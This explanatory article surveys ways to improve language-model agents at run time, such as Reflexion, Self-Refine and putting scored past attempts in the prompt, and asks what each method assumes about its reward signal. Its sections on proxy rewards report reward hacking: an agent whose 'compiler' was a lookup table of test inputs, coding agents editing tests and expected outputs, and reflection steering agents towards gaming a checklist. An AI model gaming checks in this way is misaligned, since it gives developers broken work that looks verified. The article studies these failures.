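# Improving language-model agents at run time without retraining, and what each method assumes about reward

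## The improvement loop and the reward signal it depends on

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task over several steps. The model chooses an action (such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file), reads the result, and chooses again. Developers can improve an agent by training its model further, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Run-time improvement leaves the weights unchanged. The agent may retry a task with notes on its earlier failure, draw on stored past work, produce many answers and keep one, or follow instructions that a program has rewritten. Researchers also call some of these methods test-time, inference-time or in-context improvement.

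All of these methods need a reward signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. Occasionally the signal measures exactly what the user cares about, but more often it is a proxy, such as a set of tests or another model's rating, and an agent can raise its score on a proxy without helping the user.

### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's parameters (its weights) and a scaffold around them. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", consists of prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that determines when to use each. An attempt is one complete try at a task, and a trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during it. Before every action, the scaffold assembles a context, which is the text the model reads: instructions, the task,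 the events so far, and any notes or earlier attempts.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language-model agent it has the form

π(action | state, context)

where the state is the current situation in the task. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this form with a subscript for the parameters, and locates all adaptation in the context, which grows after each step while the parameters stay constant. Suppose an agent has to repair a function that reads dates. With only the bug report in its context, it edits the function straight away in eight attempts out of ten and runs the existing tests first in the other two. Now the scaffold adds one line: the last repair broke on leap years, and nobody had run the tests. The proportions may well reverse. The weights are the same in both cases, but the policy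 for this task is different, because the policy depends on the context as well as on the weights.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context before attempt *t* as

Cₜ = (φ(τ₁, r₁), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁))

Here τ is a past trajectory, r is its reward, and φ is the procedure that turns the two into text. Much of the difference between methods is in whether φ copies the trajectory word for word, shortens it, or replaces it with a lesson.

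Changing a policy does not necessarily improve it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that the context has to contain evidence that can improve later decisions. Even a rising success rate does not show what caused the rise. Kwon and colleagues found that reversing the scores in the prompt barely altered the improvement. They also conclude that when the prompt contains raw past attempts, the model's prior abilities set the limit on success. A note can make a rare behaviour common, but it can do little if the model never produces that behaviour.

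### The common loop

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, reduce the process to a single function, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′. It takes an agent system Π, the trajectory of an attempt and the feedback on it, and returns a modified system Π′. In practice the loop runs as follows:

1. The agent makes an attempt.
2. An evaluator, which may be a program, a person or a model, produces a reward signal for the attempt.
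3. The method turns the signal into text that the model will read, or into a choice between candidates.
4. The agent tries again, on the same task or on the next one.

*Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) uses two model-based agents. An executor solves tasks with the current context, and an optimizer reads the executor's trajectories and the feedback, then edits the context for the next round.

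Step 3 is where the methods part ways. There are five main places to intervene:

- Reflection. The model writes about what went wrong and reads its own text before the next attempt, as in Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023.
- Past attempts in the prompt. The scaffold shows the model its earlier trajectories, usually with their scores.
- Selection among samples. The agent makes many attempts, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the best-scored one.
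- Memory across tasks. The agent stores notes or trajectories in a memory bank and retrieves the relevant ones when a new task arrives.
- The scaffold. A program, often itself a language model, rewrites the prompts, tools or control code and keeps the versions that score higher.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that change the system's state, which includes its prompts and memory, from methods that spend more computation on the current answer. Selecting among samples typically leaves nothing behind, so a wrong reward score affects only the current answer. But a memory bank or a rewritten prompt persists, and a wrong score that produces a stored note can mislead the agent on every later task that retrieves the note.

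Standard reinforcement learning runs a similar loop but stores the result in the weights. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines a reward as a number that the agent receives after an action, and the return as some function of the rewards that follow, in the simplest case their sum. Many versions give later rewards less weight. Training shifts the weights towards behaviour with a high expected return, so it must determine how much each action contributed to the outcome, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. If the only reward is a final pass or fail and the algorithm spreads it evenly, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions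 after it. Run-time methods face the same problem, and several have the model read the trajectory and write down its guess at the cause. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts a well-known training algorithm in this way, keeping the weights frozen and accumulating lessons in text that the model reads. Unlike a training step, which follows a calculated estimate of the direction in which expected return rises, a written lesson has no such calculation behind it, though a person can read it and delete it.

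### The true objective and the proxy reward

Let U be the true objective, which is how well an attempt serves what the user wants, and let R be the proxy reward, which is the signal available to the method. The loop can act only on R. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces, and not only for winning, might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

A developer who wants a small database program gives an agent a set of tests, each of which checks a single command, such as selecting rows, joining two tables or grouping rows. The agent edits its code until every test passes, so R is at its maximum. But when the developer runs a query that joins two tables and groups the result, the program returns the wrong rows. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built on this pattern, with visible tests for single features and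 hidden tests that combine them. The hidden tests add no new requirements, since the written specification already calls for the combinations. The difference between the two pass rates measures the gap between R and U. In an extreme case, an agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) quote in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that a proxy tracks quality well on ordinary outputs, but strong optimisation pushes towards unusual ones on which nobody has checked the proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe how the proxy and true rewards typically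 rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues count any case where an agent scores higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) flags only solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return hard-coded answers, because an ordinary bug can produce the same gap. The stricter definition seems better for diagnosing an agent, but the gap is worth measuring whatever its cause, because a broken database harms the developer just as much either way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds two requirements: the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with, and the true reward must end up below a stated threshold. Without the first requirement, an agent that raised a meaningless score would count as a reward hacker.

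Skalse and colleagues also give a formal test. Write R(π) and U(π) for the average proxy and true reward of a policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

R(π′) > R(π) and U(π′) < U(π)

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. That proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is not, so an incomplete proxy can be harmless.

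Over the set of all policies that may choose at random, they prove that two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The result has limited practical reach because it shows that some change of policy would raise one reward while lowering the other, not that any particular search will make that change. Over a finite set of policies, there are always some pairs of reward functions that meet neither condition and are still unhackable. A method that picks among twenty attempts may therefore be safe with an imperfect score, but the theorem does not guarantee that its score is one of the safe ones.

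### Where reward signals come from

Six sources account for most of the signals in use.

| Source | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A shop's website confirms an order | Consequences outside the confirmation, such as a wrong address |
| Tests | A program runs the agent's code on prepared inputs | Any behaviour that no test covers |
| Reference answer | A grader compares the agent's result with a known solution | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right result |
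| Model judge | Another language model rates a report against set criteria | Faults that the judge itself overlooks |
| Self-grading | The agent's own model scores the answer | Errors that the model makes consistently |
| User behaviour | A reader clicks, replies or accepts an edit | Harm that the user does not notice |

The boundaries between kinds of reward are not always clear. Gao and colleagues list majority voting among a model's own answers as an external reward, but every vote comes from the same model, so in terms of independence it belongs with self-grading. Even for tests, which look like the most objective source, usefulness depends on coverage and on whether the reference itself is correct, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It*. A language model may also have written the tests.

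### Five questions about a reward signal

A reward signal that works well for one method can fail for another, and a good benchmark result may depend on a signal that no real user could supply. Asking five questions about a method shows what it assumes about reward.

1. Who or what produces the signal? A person's judgement is costly and slow to collect. A program is cheap to run but checks only what its author thought of. A model judge can assess open-ended work, and Wang and colleagues warn that an agent optimised against it inherits the judge's blind spots and biases.

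2. Does the signal exist at deployment? Benchmarks come with reference answers, but a user with a new question has none. If an experiment lets the agent retry until the grader reports success, the grader has been supplying information that the deployed agent would lack.

3. What form does it take? A pass or fail is enough to stop retrying, and a number is enough to pick the best of several attempts. Revising an attempt calls for some account of what was wrong. These abilities can come apart in one evaluator: Liu and colleagues report that in JETTS, a benchmark of model judges, the judges were competitive at ranking finished answers while their written critiques did not lead to effective revisions.

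4. Does the signal stay accurate on the outputs that optimisation reaches? Agreement with human ratings on typical answers is weak evidence here. The top-scored attempt out of a thousand is not typical, and it may owe its place to the evaluator's mistake. The question grows more pressing with every additional sample or round of rewriting.

5. Can the agent influence the signal, or does the evaluator share the agent's errors? Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, beyond its power to change at will. A coding agent with write access to the test files breaks that assumption, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes changes to tests and expected outputs in its catalogue of reward hacking by coding agents. Shared errors need no interference at all. Ren and colleagues observe that a check based on agreement between a model's own answers fails when the model is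 confidently wrong, since repeated reasoning can arrive at the same wrong conclusion each time.

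## Written reflection on failed attempts

An agent that fails and retries from the same context will often fail in the same way. Reflection adds the model's own account of the failure to that context. The best-known version of this method is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023). Self-Refine, a similar method, has the model criticise its own draft without an external score. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether such criticism helps when no outside evidence supports it.

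### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three components and a small memory. The actor is a language model that produces text and actions. The evaluator scores the actor's trajectory. The self-reflection model, another prompted language model, turns the score into written advice. The loop runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task, with any stored notes in its context.
2. The evaluator returns a score, which in most of the experiments is a pass or a fail.
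3. On a pass, the loop ends and the agent returns its result.
4. On a fail, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing notes, and writes a new note.
5. The scaffold adds the note to the memory, which usually holds between one and three notes, and drops the oldest if there is no room.
6. The environment resets and the actor starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

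In step 4, the model attempts credit assignment by guessing which action caused the failure. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated bedroom has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it finds a mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, then walks to desk 2 and tries unsuccessfully to turn on the lamp from there. In its note, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

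The agent again took the mug first, so the order of the search was not the problem. Knowing the lamp's location probably helped, since the room was the same after the reset. In another example, about an actor in a television comedy, the advice in the note was to search for the person whose page had led to the wrong answer. The agent ignored this advice on its next attempt and succeeded. So a success that follows a reflection is weak evidence that the reflection was right. Notes like these concern a single task. The section on memory covers systems that carry lessons over to new tasks, such as ReasoningBank.

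### One method, three kinds of reward

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks, factual questions and programming, and each had a different evaluator.

ALFWorld is a text-only simulator of household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. It reports when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has gone wrong. The researchers tried detecting failure with a language model's verdict and with a hand-written rule. The rule triggers a reflection if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. With this rule, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retrying, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. A task counts as completed once any attempt succeeds. The rule is crude and detects only that the agent is stuck, but that is enough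 because the simulator reliably reports success.

On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator reports whether the agent's answer exactly matches the reference answer. The agent retried a question until it had failed three times in a row. On 100 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4 with a Wikipedia search tool rose from 39% to 51%.

A pass or fail usually carries little information, but on some questions it gives away the answer. One question in the paper asks which of two musicians has belonged to more bands. The agent names one, and the grader marks it wrong. On the next attempt the agent names the other and passes, even though it credits both musicians with seven bands. A fairer measure of reflection is its gain of 8 percentage points over an agent that had its last failed trajectory in the prompt but no written note.

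For programming tasks, the model creates its own reward by writing unit tests from the task description. These are short programs that call the requested function and check its output. The scaffold discards tests with invalid syntax and keeps up to six. The agent submits its code once it passes all of them, and the benchmark's hidden tests then determine whether the code is correct. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the agent scored 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single attempt by GPT-4. This was a record in 2023, but developers have long since replaced the models used.

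| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among solutions that passed the agent's own tests | Right, among solutions that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

On the Python version of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to wrong solutions that passed the tests. About one accepted solution in six was wrong, compared with one in seventy on HumanEval. When a wrong solution passes, the agent submits it without reflecting on the error.

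This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Rust version of MBPP had almost the same rate and still gained 4.5 points. GPT-4's starting score was lower in Rust, which probably helped because there was more to repair. It probably also matters that in Python, 59% of the solutions that failed the agent's own tests were correct, the highest share of the four, so the agent often set out to fix code that worked. The researchers consider this kind of error less harmful, since the agent may identify the faulty test when it reflects and leave the code alone.

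Faulty tests are especially hard to notice when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, but the model overlooks "distinct" and writes a function that returns 9 instead of 4 for the list 9, 9, 4. If it also writes a test for that list, it will probably set the expected output to 9, and the function will pass.

Even so, some tests are better than none. On the 50 hardest Rust problems, a single attempt reached 60% accuracy. Written reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the agent could not detect when its code was correct and kept editing it. Tests without reflection left accuracy at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. The sample is small, with each problem worth two percentage points, but the results suggest that tests and reflection serve different purposes and that an agent needs both.

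Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. The researchers stopped after four rounds on 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement. Its notes were unhelpful, and its queries were not varied enough for the shop's search engine. Reflection also did not help StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it.

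In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran Reflexion with small open models and confirmed the gain on code. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 59% to 76% on HumanEval, using about nine times the prompt text of a single attempt. They also found the same weakness, that successive reflections tend to repeat one another. Across five datasets, the variety of an agent's reflections correlated strongly with its success (0.76 on average). Their remedy trains an extra module to write more varied reflections, so it is not strictly a run-time method.

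### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

The errors in self-written tests are an instance of a more general problem. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts until its evaluator accepts one, with no limit on their number. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the chance that the evaluator accepts a right one, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

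pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p = 30%, a = 90% and b = 10%, then out of 100 attempts the evaluator accepts 27 of the 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so about 79% of accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where only 5% of attempts are right, an evaluator with the same a and b accepts 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones per hundred attempts, so about 32% of accepted answers are right. A larger budget does not raise this share, because the loop ends at the first acceptance, and an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

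Retrying raises the share of right answers, from 5% to 32% on the harder task. But it also turns known failures into unnoticed errors. On the harder task, with one attempt and one check, the user gets a wrong answer marked as accepted 9.5% of the time and a report of failure 86% of the time. With unlimited retries, the user never gets a report of failure, and 68% of the answers are wrong. On a task that the agent cannot solve at all, the evaluator has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten attempts.

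Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this ceiling holds whatever the computing budget. On HumanEval and MBPP, weaker models also had higher false positive rates, so no number of retries lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong accepted answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

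Reflexion's 16.3% on MBPP is the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 21% in the easier example above, not to b. Reflexion's attempts are also not independent. A good note raises p from one attempt to the next, which makes an accepted answer more trustworthy. But a note can also steer the agent towards whatever satisfies the evaluator, which raises b. The section on drift under tests describes how reflection can lead an agent to discover ways to game a checklist.

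### Self-Refine: a critique in place of a reward

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate evaluator. It uses one model with three prompts, which ask it to write a draft, give feedback on the draft, and write a new draft based on all earlier drafts and feedback. The process ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments. The model's own feedback therefore determines what to change and, within the round limit, when to stop.

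The prompts are designed to elicit feedback that names a specific fault and a remedy. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, useful feedback would point out that the loop is slow and suggest the formula N(N + 1)/2. Specific feedback made a large difference on some tasks, such as rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, where ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 when it revised without feedback.

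The gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the score for writing text that includes a long list of given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. In dialogue, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the replies, and it preferred Self-Refine's reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the first draft in 25.4%. When the researchers compared replies themselves, without knowing which was which, they preferred the refined reply in 48% of cases and the direct one in 20%, so the gain is real but smaller than GPT-4's ratings indicate.

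Mathematics scores barely improved (92.9% to 93.1%) because the model rarely found its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1% to 68.9%. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback located the error wrongly in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while only 6% came from a poor revision after good feedback.

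Later drafts are not always better. When the model invented acronyms for a title, its proposals scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25 over four rounds. The system therefore kept the draft with the highest score, but the same model wrote and scored the drafts. Self-assigned scores can inflate when they are used to choose drafts, as happens with the self-refined essays in the section on drift under model judges.

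### Reference answers as a stopping rule

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported progress came from the design of the experiments. They define intrinsic self-correction as revision by the model alone, without feedback from people, tools or reference answers. Several earlier studies had used the reference answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. The researchers ran the same procedure with and without the reference answer, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

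| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reference answer decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If a model stops revising once its answer matches the reference answer, its score cannot fall, because it never revises a right answer. Even random guessing can then look like reasoning. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each, GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it then guessed at random among the four remaining options, up to twice and without repeating itself, it would correct half of those errors and reach 87.9% accuracy. With actual self-correction, it reached 89.7%.

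Without the reference answer, accuracy fell for every model that Huang and colleagues tested on these two benchmarks. They attribute the losses to the model's inability to judge whether its reasoning is correct. Asking the model to look for problems also pushes it to change its answer. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a model that reconsiders its first choice easily switches to another.

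They raise two further objections. First, debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, can be less accurate than voting with the same number of responses. With nine responses on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0%, while a simple majority vote over separate answers scored 88.2%. Second, refinement can appear to help because the starting prompt was weak. One Self-Refine task required including all the given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. After the researchers added that instruction, a single draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67.0% first reported after refinement. Refining that draft lowered the figure to 75.1%.

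The objection about reference answers applies to Reflexion's HotPotQA results but not to its programming results, where the agent ran tests it had written itself. Huang and colleagues recommend feedback from running code. The objection applies only partly to the ALFWorld results, because the success signal there comes from the environment and a deployed agent may have a similar signal. As for the extra computation, Madaan and colleagues had compared a refined output with four separate first drafts, and human judges preferred the refined one to all four. Critique seems able to improve style and coverage, but in 2023 it seems to have done little for the correctness of reasoning.

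### Do newer models correct themselves?

Some newer models can correct their own answers, so the claim that models cannot do this is now too strong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without outside feedback. The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the task is to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and Gemini's from 97% to 100%. At most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong.

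On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, revision helped about as often as it hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Revision clearly lowered scores in one case, the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. The study compares revision with a single answer and not with other uses of the same computation, so the objection about extra computation still applies.

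A second look is also riskier for a model that is usually right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% gains 13.6 points. A model that starts at 95% loses 1.8, because there are so many more right answers to spoil. At that level, revision has to be 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to break even.

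Zhang measured both rates on open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. One of the largest gains was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The starting score is so low for school arithmetic that a weak first prompt is the more likely explanation, as it was for Self-Refine. Using a program to decide from the first answer whether to revise turned one model's loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2, but these results are exploratory, and on other tasks the same approach blocked most of the useful corrections.

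Open-ended work is harder, because the model may not know what a good answer has to contain. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. An answer passed only if it met every criterion. Over five rounds without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini reached 75.8% when it was shown the criteria but not told which ones it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when the prompt listed the missed criteria.

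That last figure overstates the models' ability. The researchers built most of the checklists from reference answers, so a missed criterion can reveal part of the solution, much as "incorrect" did in the question about the two musicians. The gain from the full checklist is more informative because it suggests these models could make the repairs once they knew the standard. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and their successors probably score higher.

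*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, rarely change an answer when they reflect on it unprompted. The paper examined what eight such models wrote after they first reached a candidate answer in mathematics. More than 90% of these reflections kept the answer as it was, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Together, the reflections added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy and took up 17% to 48% of the text. The method leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before it first states an answer, so it understates how much checking the models do.

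A model's written text may also be a poor record of how it corrects mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was correct even though the error remained in the text, and explicit corrections appeared in fewer than 6%. If a model can repair a mistake without mentioning it, its written account of a failure may not describe what changes on the next attempt.

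The question is less stark for agents that act in an environment, because each action brings new evidence. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed a single instruction for agents built on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, encouraging them to stop and report when they met difficulties. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice on the task. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Costs also rose, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of pausing from that of additional computation.

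### The five questions applied to reflection

1. Who or what produces the signal? In Reflexion it is a rule, a model's verdict, a reference answer or a set of self-written tests, depending on the task. In Self-Refine it is the model's own critique. A result for "reflection" therefore means little until one knows which of these was in use.

2. Does the signal exist at deployment? Self-written tests and self-critique do, and reference answers do not. Reflexion also needs an environment that resets. An agent can retry a purchase in a simulated shop, but a real order or a sent email may be impossible to undo.

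3. What form does it take? A pass or fail is enough to start a reflection, because the model supplies the explanation. That explanation is a guess, and the evaluator scores only the next attempt, never the explanation itself.

4. Does the signal stay accurate on the outputs that optimisation reaches? With a handful of retries the pressure is mild. It grows with the number of attempts, and it grows fastest on hard tasks, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and each gets its own chance to slip through.

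5. Can the agent influence the signal, or does the evaluator share the agent's errors? When the same model writes the code and the tests, one misreading of the task can corrupt both. Self-critique is more exposed still, since there is no program run to contradict the model. A simulator's report that the lamp is on is much safer, provided that the agent can only affect it by switching on the lamp.

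## Past attempts and their scores placed in the prompt

The scaffold can put earlier attempts into the prompt, each with its numerical reward, and have the model try again. This is simpler than reflection, which turns a failed attempt into a written lesson. Researchers call the simpler method in-context reinforcement learning. The term first described small networks trained from scratch to learn this way, but here it means using an ordinary language model with fixed weights. Some researchers also use the term for reflection guided by rewards, as in an experiment in the section on drift under tests.

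The method improves results on several benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards have much to do with it.

### The algorithm

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, kept the method as bare as possible, so that any improvement would have to come from the model and not from clever code around it. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from all earlier attempts and their rewards, the task description and a short instruction. Before the first attempt, the history is empty.
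2. The model produces a response.
3. A reward function scores the response, either once at the end or after each step.
4. The scaffold adds the response and its rewards to the history and returns to step 1, for a fixed number of attempts.

The model's only feedback is a number labeled "Reward", with no further explanation. The scaffold does not filter or reorder past attempts, so failures stay in the prompt as long as the context window has room.

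The instruction in step 1 is based on the standard distinction in reinforcement learning between exploration, trying something new to find out how good it is, and exploitation, using what has worked best so far. The exploration instruction is to write a response that differs completely from every earlier one, and the exploitation instruction is to write one that will earn a higher reward. In the "preset" version, the two instructions alternate. In the "autonomous" version, the prompt includes both, and the model picks one each time.

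One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In an attempt on 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model adds 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and adds 4 to get 10. After each step, the evaluator judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It gives 3 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible", so the three steps score 3, 3 and 0. The scores show that the mistake is in the last step, and a new attempt that multiplies 6 by 4 instead solves the puzzle. If the whole attempt received a single score, the model would have to work out which step was wrong.

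### Results on puzzles, science tasks and writing

| Method | Game of 24, puzzles solved | ScienceWorld, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (independent attempts, best one kept) | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Past attempts and scores, preset | 90% | 88 |
| Past attempts and scores, autonomous | 84% | 87 |

Both columns give the running maximum, which is each method's best score so far on each task. The 90% is therefore the share of puzzles solved at least once in 50 attempts, not the chance that a particular attempt is right. The success rate of single attempts rose and fell as the instructions alternated. To give a user one answer, an agent would have to identify a correct attempt. In the Game of 24, a few lines of code can do this by checking the arithmetic, but most tasks offer no such check.

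GPT-4.1 solved the puzzles and supplied the reward by scoring its own steps. Song and colleagues used the true result to pick the best-of-N winner, so the best-of-N score is as generous as the running maximum.

The gap between 49% and 90% still shows that something in the growing prompt led the model to answers it would hardly ever have produced otherwise. With step-by-step reasoning and one attempt, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had a 6% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. They solved only about half, so the other half must have been almost impossible to solve by independent sampling. The cause of the improvement could be the scores, the instruction to be different, or seeing what had already failed.

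ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of school science experiments, such as melting or boiling a substance. It awards points for reaching subgoals, and Song and colleagues used these points as both the reward and the measure of success. With their method, GPT-4.1 mini scored 5 points higher than with Self-Refine and 14 higher than with Reflexion. Part of the lead over Reflexion may come from keeping more history, since Reflexion usually keeps only the three latest notes. Song and colleagues' method also did worse when they limited it to the last three attempts.

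In a creative writing task, the comparison used the method's 50th attempt, not its best. A model judge preferred that text to Reflexion's best of 50 in 59% of comparisons, and to the best of 50 independent drafts in 94%. But the reward also came from a model, which rated coherence, so the result may partly reflect preferences that the two judges share.

The advantage is slightly less consistent across open models than Song and colleagues describe. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% of the problems when given past attempts and their scores, and 83% with Self-Refine. With Phi-4, a smaller model, the method tied with Reflexion on two competitions.

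### Evidence that the scores matter

Song and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which ones affect performance. Setting every reward to 0 lowered performance by an amount they plot but do not state. Asking only for different responses, with no rewards in the prompt, did clearly worse than the full method. Asking only for higher-scoring responses, with rewards in the prompt, did about as well as alternating the two instructions, so the alternation seems to contribute little.

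Neither test isolates the value of the scores. A prompt full of zeros labels every near miss as a complete failure, so it is not neutral and may drive the model away from good partial solutions. The exploration-only version removes both the scores and the request for improvement.

A better test used text the model could not have memorised. Song and colleagues took 30 research papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended and asked the model to write each abstract from the title alone. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that also appears in the generated one. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With past attempts and scores in the prompt, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

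This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the score was the model's only source of information about the hidden abstract. But recall does not penalise extra words, so a model can raise it by writing more, even if the additions are inaccurate. The experiment also had no version with false scores, so it does not rule out that abstracts simply grew longer as examples accumulated in the prompt. Finally, computing the reward required the real abstract, which someone who needed a model to write it would not have.

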